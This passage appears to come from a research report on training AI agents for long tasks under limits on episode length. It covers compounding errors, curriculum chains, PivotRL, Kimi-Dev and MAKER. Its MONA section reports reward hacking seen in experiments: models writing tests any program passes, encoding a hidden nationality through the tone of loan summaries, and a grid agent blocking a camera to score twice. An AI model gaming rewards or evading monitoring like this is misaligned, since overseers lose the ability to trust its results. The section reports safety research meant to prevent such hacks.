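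This hints that developers can favour agentic skill over mathematics to some extent. It doesn't show that agentic training harms mathematics or fails to help it, because the method forces the second component to be uncorrelated with the first. If agentic training raised every score, the benefit would show up as general capability. The analysis also predates the 2026 models, and the number of components may not be stable. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study of language models found three underlying factors and another found only one.

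A controlled experiment could answer the question. Researchers would start from a model that has already had long-reasoning RL and train two copies with equal compute, one with more long-reasoning RL and the other with agentic RL. They would test both on hard short problems without tools. An open model would be enough. The first copy is needed as a control because almost any extra training might raise the scores a little.

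### When the two kinds of training conflict

Some experiments suggest that reasoning and agentic training can interfere with each other. Yu and colleagues started agentic RL from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model already trained to reason at length, and gave it mathematics problems and a code interpreter. It scored well from the start but rarely used the interpreter. Its tool calls fell almost to zero during training, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. RL can only reinforce behavior that a model tries, and this model could usually earn the reward by reasoning without the interpreter.

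Fine-tuning the model first on examples of good tool use fixed this, but after RL it only matched a version that started from an ordinary instruction-following model. Yu and colleagues think the reasoning model had to unlearn its habit of relying on reasoning alone while it learned to use tools, and that the two processes interfered with each other. They also report that reasoning models do use search engines when a question requires knowledge the models lack, so the problem may be limited to tasks the models can already solve by reasoning.

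*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that work with images. When tools were optional, the model used them in about 27% of attempts at the start of RL, and the rate stayed between 20% and 35% throughout. Among questions where some attempts used tools, every attempt with tools failed on about 40% of questions, while every attempt without tools failed on about 25%. When every attempt with tools fails, GRPO has no successful tool use to reinforce.

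The conflict may come from shared parameters as well as habits. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) finds that the parameter changes that improve reasoning often point in a different direction from those that improve tool use. The researchers therefore gave each skill its own small set of added parameters, so that updates for one no longer disturbed the other. This method beat joint training across thirteen benchmarks of document search and database queries, and performed nearly as well as two separate models.

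A trained agent may also do worse on some short problems than the model it came from. Yu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved 47.4% of AIME 2025 problems without tools but only 16.3% with them. After fine-tuning and agentic RL, it solved 70.0% with tools. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the trained model scored 26.8% with tools, while the original had scored 35.1% without them. Yu and colleagues didn't test the trained model without tools, so its unaided ability may have risen or fallen.

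A developer under the moderate restriction would avoid this conflict but would probably gain only a small advantage on short problems, because DeepSeek and Moonshot can already reduce such interference by training separate specialists before the final distillation.

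## Whether skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones

If a long task is only a series of short steps, a developer may not need long training episodes. The developer could instead train a model to take each step very reliably and expect it to finish the whole task.

Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The model then completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

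H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error fails the task. The task length H at which it has a 50% chance of success is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. For an 80% chance, H falls to about 22 and 223 steps.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the task length a model can handle. A rise in accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% would hardly show up on a short test, but it increases that length from 346 steps to 693. METR's time horizon could therefore keep doubling while the gains on each step become tiny.

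This is encouraging for a restricted developer, who has many ways to improve a model's accuracy on single steps without long episodes. But under the formula, a small gap in per-step accuracy can make a large difference to the length of task a model can handle. If a rival's model gets 99.9% of steps right and the restricted developer's gets 99.8%, the rival's model can handle tasks twice as long.

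Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but its only effects outside itself were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a run of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple subtask has failed at a short task rather than a long one.

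### Repairs and repeated mistakes

The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that every mistake is fatal. If the model repairs a share r of its mistakes, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps do lasting damage. When that number is small, the length at a 50% chance of success becomes

H ≈ 0.69 ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − r)]

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. If it can repair nine in ten of its mistakes, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes. Agentic RL seems to improve a model's ability to repair mistakes, so a developer that doesn't use agentic RL may have to rely more on avoiding them.

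The assumption of independent steps is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate would have to get about 4.5% of turns wrong to do so badly.

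To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were right, so long inputs explain part of the drop. It fell further as the share of mistakes rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with another error. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after one with mistakes.

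Self-conditioning matters most when mistakes can be repaired, because if one mistake already ruins the task, later ones make no difference. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of them. It would finish a 500-step task 61% of the time. If seeing one of its own mistakes, even a repaired one, raised its error rate to 5% for the rest of the task, it would finish only about 14% of the time.

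Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have taught them to aim for success instead of continuing the text in front of them. Or they may have avoided the effect by working out each turn afresh, without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason, which suggests that not looking back explains at least part of the result.

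These models are now old, but the result is relevant to both restrictions. A developer under the moderate restriction can still train reasoning models and so probably avoids most self-conditioning. A developer under the strict restriction could instead delete old turns from the model's input, but might delete something the task needs.

Reasoning also extended how much a model could do in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add the numbers assigned to many words at once, models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But a model can in principle add numbers in parallel, so these results may be weak evidence about tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

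### Chains of easy problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL on short problems teaches a model to solve long ones. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small open model, on chains of school mathematics problems in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet in the second problem costs ten times that, and the $5 its buyer still needs becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third. The model answers the whole chain at once and is rewarded only for the last answer. Training starts with single problems and adds one problem at a time, up to chains of five.

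Before this training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 57% of chains of three and 39% of chains of five. The table shows its actual results before training and after different kinds of RL with equal compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
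| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| One to five, in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

RL on single problems raised accuracy on them by four points. By the formula, the score on chains of five problems should then have risen by about ten points, but it rose by only 0.3. Motwani and colleagues conclude that solving chains requires skills that practice on single problems cannot teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

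Training on chains of school problems taught some of this skill, which carried over to somewhat longer chains. A model trained on chains of up to three problems more than doubled its score on chains of four, from 6.7% to 15.6%. After the full course of training, the model solved 2 to 4% of chains of six to eight, compared with almost none before. It kept its lead over the original model on these chains even with 128 attempts, so training probably did more than improve its odds on chains the original model could already solve. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary RL on the same school problems raised it only to 6.9%.

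Training in stages matters because a model that starts on long chains almost never earns the final reward. The same problem appears in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), where a final reward left only about 0.2% of attempts usable in one setting. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the required batch size grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly on full-length chains, but only in proportion to length in a staged curriculum, because the model has nearly mastered each length before it moves on.

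The proof assumes that practice on shorter chains can't improve the skill specific to longer ones, so only the experiments can provide evidence that short training fails to carry over.

h1 also does less for a restricted developer than it might seem. It needs only short problems as raw material, but its training attempts get longer at every stage, and the reward at the end covers the whole chain. The saving is in data. When the researchers used more short chains and fewer long ones, they could reach about the same accuracy, but only by spending more compute.

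*R-HORIZON* found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. It links problems so that a correct answer to one restores the original numbers in the next, so chaining doesn't make any single problem harder. The table shows results on MATH500, and its last column gives the score expected on chains of eight problems if errors were independent.

| Further RL on | Single problems | Chains of eight | Chains of eight, if errors were independent |
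|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.6% | 11.8% | 59% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% | 69% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 64% |

RL on single problems made the model slightly better at those problems and slightly worse at long chains of them. Training on chains of four problems raised its score on chains of eight most of the way to the score the formula predicts. A model may therefore need some practice at joining problems together, but the practice chains don't necessarily have to be as long as the full task.

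Some of what a model learns from long tasks may be fairly simple. *R-HORIZON* notes that models given many problems often stop after answering only some of them. A modest number of longer examples could probably teach a model to keep going.

Larger models also do better on chains of problems, though not consistently. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 93.7% of single AIME 2024 problems and 69.2% of chains of five, close to the 72% expected if errors were independent. On AIME 2025 it solved 92.3% of single problems but only 29.2% of chains of five, compared with the 67% expected from independent errors. This may be because the newer problems take more reasoning. Accuracy tends to drop sharply once a model's reasoning passes a certain length, and chains of harder problems reach that length sooner.

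### Longer versions of the same puzzle

The chains test reasoning within one answer. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and Yonsei University studied agents that act over many turns. Their tasks included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and a simulated shopping website. In Sudoku, they could lengthen the task by leaving more cells empty while keeping the decisions equally hard. According to a note on labindex, most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

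Longer puzzles made training unstable, because fewer attempts earned a reward and it was harder to tell which moves had mattered. Kim and colleagues made training steadier and improved performance on long puzzles by either letting the agent combine several moves into one action or dividing the puzzle into subgoals. Agents trained on short puzzles could also often solve longer ones without more training. The only figures for this come from an automated summary of the study, WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), so they may be unreliable. The summary reports that agents trained on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve grids with 45, and it attributes this to greater accuracy on each move.

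This seems to conflict with h1, where better single-problem accuracy hardly helped with chains, but the tasks differ in two ways. An agent that fills 20 cells has already practised taking many steps in a row, unlike a model that solves single problems. The Sudoku grid also shows the result of every earlier move, so the agent has no intermediate answers to remember.

According to the same summary, the agents could handle more steps of a familiar kind but struggled when a puzzle needed a solving technique they had not seen in training. This limit matters more for real work, because a longer software project usually involves new kinds of steps as well as more of the old ones.

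Skill carried over much less well in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), which used SFT instead of RL. After training on four-step workflows, Qwen3-1.7B completed every four-step task, a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Even when the model had a fully correct history, its accuracy in choosing the right action fell after the fourth step, to 68.8% on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on 16-step tasks.

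Four more steps at 68.8% accuracy gives a 22% chance of finishing, close to the quarter the model managed, so errors did compound roughly as the formula predicts. The simple arithmetic goes wrong because the model's perfect accuracy on short tasks didn't last beyond the length it had practised. Training on the longer tasks changed this. The longer workflows also gave the model more and larger pieces of earlier work to deal with, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

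The horizon an agent is trained at can also affect how long it persists. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, agents trained at the shortest horizon, 4K, tended to give up too early, while those trained at 16K often kept going too long. On one web-scraping task, agents trained at 16K often produced a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script trying to fix it. On a text-editing task, the agent trained at 8K succeeded in five of eight attempts. The agent trained at 16K succeeded in three of eight and took almost twice as many rounds on average. The difference of two successes could easily be chance, but the extra rounds are consistent with agents trained at 16K going on too long.

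### Is the instability permanent?

The instability of training on long episodes may come largely from current methods. If so, better methods could reduce the advantage a restricted developer gains by avoiding such episodes. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), the study that trained a leading AppWorld agent with only a final reward, argues that the apparent ceiling on such training for small open models results from faults in common practice. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports that on Sudoku tasks needing at least 15 moves, an agent trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while an agent trained with the paper's proposed method stayed close to the shortest solution.

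*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the noise in each update depends on the model's attempts and on the baseline to which the trainer compares their rewards, so length alone does not determine it. Any advantage a restricted developer gets from steadier training could therefore shrink as RL methods improve.

The compute needed to train on longer problems may also grow more slowly than the exponential argument suggests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* using ScaleLogic, a generator of logic puzzles. The model reads a set of facts and rules and picks the one conclusion that follows from them. Each wrong option has a proof that fails because one fact or rule has been removed or altered. ScaleLogic can vary the depth of the proof, D, separately from the richness of the logic, which ranges from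 plain "if-then" rules to rules with "and", "not", "or" and "for all".

The number of RL steps, T, that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy closely followed a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

The number of training steps grew as a power of proof depth, with an exponent γ of 1.04 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth took about twice as many steps with the simplest logic and six times as many with the richest. If the law held up to ten times the depth, training would take about 11 times as many steps with the simplest logic and 400 times as many with the richest. Total compute probably grows faster than the number of steps, because deeper proofs are likely to need longer answers, which take more compute per step.

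Training on the richer logic also helped more outside the puzzles, raising the average score on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points. These gains continued as training went on, while those from simpler logic levelled off early. The kinds of steps a model practises may therefore matter as much as how many it takes in a row, and a restricted developer can still add more kinds.

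### Which of these methods obey a restriction

Several of these experiments seem to support short training but use methods that one or both restrictions would forbid.

| Study | Training | Strict restriction | Moderate restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* | SFT on four-step workflows | Allowed | Allowed |
| Motwani and colleagues | RL on chains of up to five problems, answered at once | Doubtful, as the answers get longer at each stage | Allowed |
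| *R-HORIZON* | RL on chains, with up to 40,000 tokens per answer | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Wang and colleagues | RL on logic puzzles, answered at once | Depends on the length of the reasoning | Allowed |
| Kim and colleagues | RL on puzzles that take many turns | Forbidden | Forbidden if one reward covers the whole puzzle |

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that skill learned in short agentic training carries over to long tasks, but the moderate restriction would rule out much of their method, even on the short puzzles. The experiments that this restriction clearly allows are mostly about reasoning within a single answer. Both restrictions allow SFT on four-step workflows, but the skill learned that way mostly failed to carry over.

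*Reasoning Cache* comes closer to what a restricted developer needs. It uses RL only on short attempts and reports that the model can then keep improving at lengths about ten times those it saw in training. Its test-time method exploits a difference between how well models summarise and how well they generate text. The moderate restriction would permit this training, as would the strict one if the attempts were short enough. But the method extends reasoning, and an agent would also have to keep track of what it had changed in the world. A summary that left out one edited file could cause trouble much later.

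A model could also be trained to read a very long document and give a short answer, which would comply with both restrictions. This isn't the same as practising a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes between how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in, and whether information persists between sessions. Still, better handling of long inputs could plausibly help an agent, because accuracy in the running-total experiment declined on long inputs even without earlier mistakes. Motwani and colleagues measured transfer in the opposite direction and found that practice on chained problems raised the score on LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents, from 35.0% to 37.9%.

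### From puzzles to a week of work

The increases in task length in these experiments are small compared with what developers want. Going from 30 empty Sudoku cells to 45 makes the task 50% longer, and going from chains of four to chains of eight doubles its length. A developer that trains an agent on one-hour tasks and wants it to do a 40-hour week of work needs skill to carry over to tasks 40 times as long. Even the tenfold extension in *Reasoning Cache* would fall short of that.

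The puzzles also leave out much of what makes real tasks hard. *The Horizon Gap* lists some typical failures of agents on long jobs, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or gradually drifting from the goal. Keeping a running total tests hardly any of these, because the model receives the next step of the plan at every turn. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

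In other ways, the puzzles may make short training look worse than it is. A model gets no warning when it answers a problem wrong partway through a mathematics chain, and it gets no credit unless the final answer is right. When an agent makes a mistake in programming, a test often fails, so the agent can see that something needs fixing. Most of the training experiments also used models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and *R-HORIZON* found that larger models generally lose less accuracy when problems are chained. A much larger model might need little practice on long tasks, or might get enough of it from pretraining.

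## Rewarding single steps and using fixed workflows instead of whole-task rewards

Under the moderate restriction, a developer may train a model on the steps of a long task, as long as each step earns only its own score. Scoring a single step is hard because a program can test finished code but can't tell, when an agent opens its first file, whether the code will eventually pass. Researchers have tried comparing the step with what an expert did at the same point, asking an overseer how promising it looks, and dividing the task in advance into pieces that a program can check.

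### Practising one turn at a time

*PivotRL* (2026), from Nvidia and UC Berkeley, describes a method that starts from records of other models' complete attempts. The trainer stops a record partway through, has the model try the next action several times, and rewards any try that a checker accepts. SFT would instead train the model to copy every action in the records.

The simplest version of this didn't work. The researchers picked turns at random and rewarded the model only for reproducing the expert's action exactly. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, the model scored 57.34%, slightly below the 58.44% it reached with SFT on the same records. The researchers found two causes. At 71% of the randomly chosen turns, the model's attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Exact matching also rejected actions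 that would have worked as well as the expert's.

The full method works like this:

1. Cut each record into turns. Every turn gives a situation (everything that has happened so far) and the expert's next action.
2. Before training, have the model try each turn several times. Score the tries with a checker that accepts any action it considers equivalent to the expert's.
3. Keep only the turns with mixed results and a low average score. The researchers call these pivots.
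4. Run GRPO on the pivots, with a single turn as the whole episode.

The researchers prove that, in an idealised version of the update, the learning signal at a turn is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. If the model succeeds with probability p, that is

√(p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.14 when it succeeds 2% of the time. Removing the filter lowered the τ²-Bench score from 63.81% to 59.68%.

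The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model, on four kinds of agentic task separately:

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.35% | 58.44% | 63.81% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.42% | 13.75% | 20.00% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 2.50% | 1.50% | 11.30% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real code) | 19.07% | 37.40% | 32.67% |

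PivotRL did better than SFT on three benchmarks and worse on software. Part of the reason may be that the software checker compared only the name of the tool, so a model that opened the wrong file earned the same reward as one that opened the right file. A gain of more than 13 points on software is surprisingly large for such a limited check.

PivotRL also did much less damage to other skills than SFT did. On eight benchmarks outside the training subject, SFT lowered scores by 9.83 points on average, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged. The worst case was SFT on command-line tasks, which cut the model's AIME 2025 score from 86.04% to 21.56%. After PivotRL on the same tasks, the model scored 82.92%. This matters to a developer who wants one model to handle both hard short problems and long tasks.

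### What PivotRL leaves out

On SWE-bench Verified, PivotRL reached 32.67% after the model had taken about 133,000 turns in training. End-to-end RL, which trains on whole attempts, needed about 542,000 turns to reach the same score and took about 5.5 times as long on the same number of machines.

This shows that PivotRL takes less computation to reach that score. It doesn't show that the two methods perform equally well in the end, because 32.67% was PivotRL's best result and end-to-end RL might have kept improving. The count of turns also omits the work of producing the expert records and trying out each turn in advance. SFT on the same records had already reached 37.40%.

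Nvidia used PivotRL on a large scale to train Nemotron-3-Super. During the RL stage that included it, the model's score rose from 12.87% to 61.33% on SWE-bench Verified and from 48% to 64% on τ²-Bench. The same stage included other RL for reasoning and chat, so PivotRL may not account for all of the gains. Nvidia also used SFT and end-to-end RL on whole tasks for the model's agentic training. It kept whole-task RL even though PivotRL needs much less compute, which suggests that it expected whole-task RL to add something.

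Whole-task RL could give the model practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In PivotRL, the model always starts from a situation that an expert created, so it may sometimes have to deal with an expert's mistake but never with the results of its own earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues found that agentic RL helps most after errors, so PivotRL may miss much of the benefit of the training it is supposed to replace.

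A trainer could fix this by starting from the model's own unfinished attempts. But then there is no expert action to compare with, so someone has to judge the model's next move on its merits.

### Scoring a step by its promise

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) at Google DeepMind, a method that relies on such judgements. For safety reasons, they wanted to stop models from learning multi-step reward hacks, where a model earns a high reward through a plan that its developers would reject if they understood it.

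Ordinary RL and MONA train a model to choose the action that maximises different things:

ordinary RL: immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the whole task. Suppose an agent building a payment system spends a turn writing tests. The tests earn no reward by themselves, but the overseer expects them to be useful and approves. If they later turn out to be useless, the score for writing them doesn't change. This turns Carlsmith's picture of step-by-step supervision into a training rule and reduces the optimisation horizon to one step.

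Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the trainer scored with the model's own tests. The trainer rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

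The second setting was a loan application. The model first summarised the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality.

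In the last setting, a simple agent pushed blocks around a grid. It earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents with a long optimisation horizon learned to block the camera's view and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some of the horizons that were long enough, it still didn't learn to block the camera.

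### How much performance MONA gives up

These tests show little loss of performance from using MONA. It improved the programs, and in the loan task it lost only the accuracy that came from cheating. But the researchers chose tasks with a faulty reward and an obvious honest solution, which favour MONA. When the final reward is reliable, as it is for a formal proof, MONA's protection is less useful, and the method can still lose good plans that the overseer fails to recognise.

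Farquhar and colleagues expect this loss. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until they saw how well it worked, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly. They write that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition". They advise against using it on current systems, where they think people can still catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

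The tests also provide little evidence about long tasks. Both settings with a language model had only two steps, and the grid was a toy environment. No experiment so far has compared MONA with whole-task RL on something like a 500-step programming job. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) and David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed whether this kind of training could produce AI smarter than humans. Farquhar and colleagues think it could exceed human performance, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced.

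A developer could calculate the approval without human judgement, for example by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the action by the result. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, the summaries again conveyed the hidden nationality, because the frozen copy also picked up on their tone. A step score derived from the outcome can therefore bring back the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It arguably also breaks the moderate restriction, since the reward for one step again depends on what happens many steps later.

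As a compromise, the trainer can let the model optimise for its next M steps and use approval for everything beyond them. In the grid, a larger M generally improved performance but also made the camera trick more likely. A regulator or a cautious developer could use M as an adjustable limit, for example 10 steps in a 500-step task, instead of choosing between one step and all of them.

Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence about step scores on longer tasks. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made the agent much more reliable when it had few turns. In BFCL, nobody can calculate the exact value of a tool call, so they tried two methods that estimate it from final results. PPO trains a second model to predict how an attempt will turn out, and GiGPO compares actions taken from the same situation. With a quarter of the usual turns, Qwen3-4B solved 4.2% of tasks within eight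 attempts after PPO and 3.4% after GiGPO, compared with 2.5% after ordinary GRPO. With the usual number of turns, the scores were 33.4%, 31.3% and 30.2%, respectively.

The gains on BFCL are small. A developer under the moderate restriction also couldn't use either method there, because both still depend on the final result. Zhu and colleagues conclude that accurate step scores help but are impractical to obtain for most real applications.

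### Turning an agent's job into a fixed workflow

A developer can avoid judging steps in the middle of a task by choosing the steps beforehand. In software, people call such systems "Agentless", after an early example. The system always prompts the model to find the relevant files, then edit them, then write a test, and each prompt needs one answer. The model doesn't decide what to do next.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot trained a 72-billion-parameter model for this kind of workflow. The model plays two roles. As BugFixer, it finds the faulty files and writes a patch. As TestWriter, it writes a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

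Moonshot started from the open model Qwen2.5-72B, midtrained it on about 150 billion tokens, largely bug reports and fixes from GitHub, and then ran SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It used RL only for editing, because the model was already good at finding files. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the known tests for the bug and 0 otherwise. A new test earned 1 if it failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code. The model's answers grew longer as its scores rose, within a limit of 64,000 tokens that included the files. The moderate restriction allows this training, but the strict one would forbid it.

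When the finished model works on a bug, it writes 40 patches and 40 tests. The system discards tests that don't fail on the old code, runs every patch against the rest, and gives each patch a score:

score = (share of failing tests that now pass) + (share of passing tests that still pass)

It submits the patch with the highest score. This solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.0% for one patch and one test. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote among 40 patches, so much of the gain came from running the code.

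Agents without a fixed workflow scored higher than Kimi-Dev. Yang and colleagues list single-attempt results of 69.2% for Moonshot's own Kimi K2, 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 74.9% for GPT-5. Kimi K2 is about 14 times the size of Kimi-Dev, so the difference isn't all due to the workflow. The same model sometimes did about as well both ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% in a workflow with 40 patches and 49.0% as an agent with one attempt, though the agent was probably more time-efficient.

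All these scores, and PivotRL's on the same benchmark, should be read with some caution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. A 12-point gap between two versions of one system is probably still meaningful, but a gap between models from different companies is much less informative.

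### From the workflow to a free agent

Yang and colleagues see the workflow mainly as preparation for agentic work. They fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave it tools, and let it take up to 100 turns. It solved 48.6% of the benchmark problems with one attempt each. With ten attempts per problem, the agent solved 74.0% at least once, slightly more than the workflow solved with thirty.

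To see what the workflow training contributed, they fine-tuned earlier versions of the model on the same recordings. With only 100 recordings, Kimi-Dev matched the best score the original Qwen model reached with all 5,016. Midtraining accounts for much of this. Once it had 200 recordings, a version with midtraining but no RL did about as well as Kimi-Dev.

RL on single answers seemed to help with long attempts. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit on turns, Kimi-Dev kept solving more problems beyond 70 turns, while the original model levelled off at about 50 and the midtrained one at about 60. They suggest that a model that learns to check its reasoning in a long answer also learns to check its work over many turns.

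The gain in recovery looks modest, though. Yang and colleagues checked the agent's first fix in each attempt, before the agent had tested it. Over three runs, the first fix was correct 484 times for the agent based on the original model and 605 times for the one based on Kimi-Dev. Testing and revising then added 94 successes for the original model and 113 for Kimi-Dev, so 121 of Kimi-Dev's 140 extra successes came from better first fixes. Agentic RL had nearly the opposite effect in Zhu's experiments, where it improved repairs much more than ordinary actions. This suggests that the two kinds of training may complement each other, although the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

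### A million steps without a mistake

The example most favourable to dividing a task required no training. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Leading reasoning models usually failed with more than five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution themselves.

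MAKER asks for each move in a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the position of the disks and the last move. The model replies with the next move and the new position. MAKER throws away replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they are more often wrong. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.

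If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the chance that the right one wins is

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ]

GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so it would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to 99.9%. MAKER used this lead and made no mistakes.

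Voting works best on very small pieces of a task. If each call had to make 1,000 moves before the vote, two calls would rarely agree on all of them. With a 1% error rate per move, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on every move, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

Several features make this puzzle unusually easy to divide into steps. The complete strategy is available from the start, so no step requires discovering anything. A short list of disk positions is all the information needed for the next call. The moves are about equally hard, and each has one right answer, so the system can count votes by matching identical replies. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, which let them measure the model's error rate and choose k before the full run.

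A software project has hardly any of these features. Ten good programmers would write ten different patches, so the system would need a way to tell which are equivalent. The state of the project includes the reasons for earlier decisions, which may not be in the code. Some steps are also much harder than others. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, then by the formula it needs a lead of 42 votes, which takes about 210 replies per step, to have a 95% chance of finishing a million steps. If it is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

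Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution and left out insight, the work of coming up with a plan. They had some early success with having models divide the task themselves, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which also has a well-known method. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way.

### Someone has to know the middle of the task

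Whole-task RL needs a task and a way to check the final result. Each of these alternatives also needs someone to know something about what happens in between:

| Method | What earns the reward | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| *PivotRL* | An acceptable next action | Good partial attempts, and a test of which actions are equivalent |
| Farquhar and colleagues | A step's immediate result plus approval | An overseer who recognises a promising step |
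| Yang and colleagues | A patch or test that works | The workflow, and bugs with known fixes |
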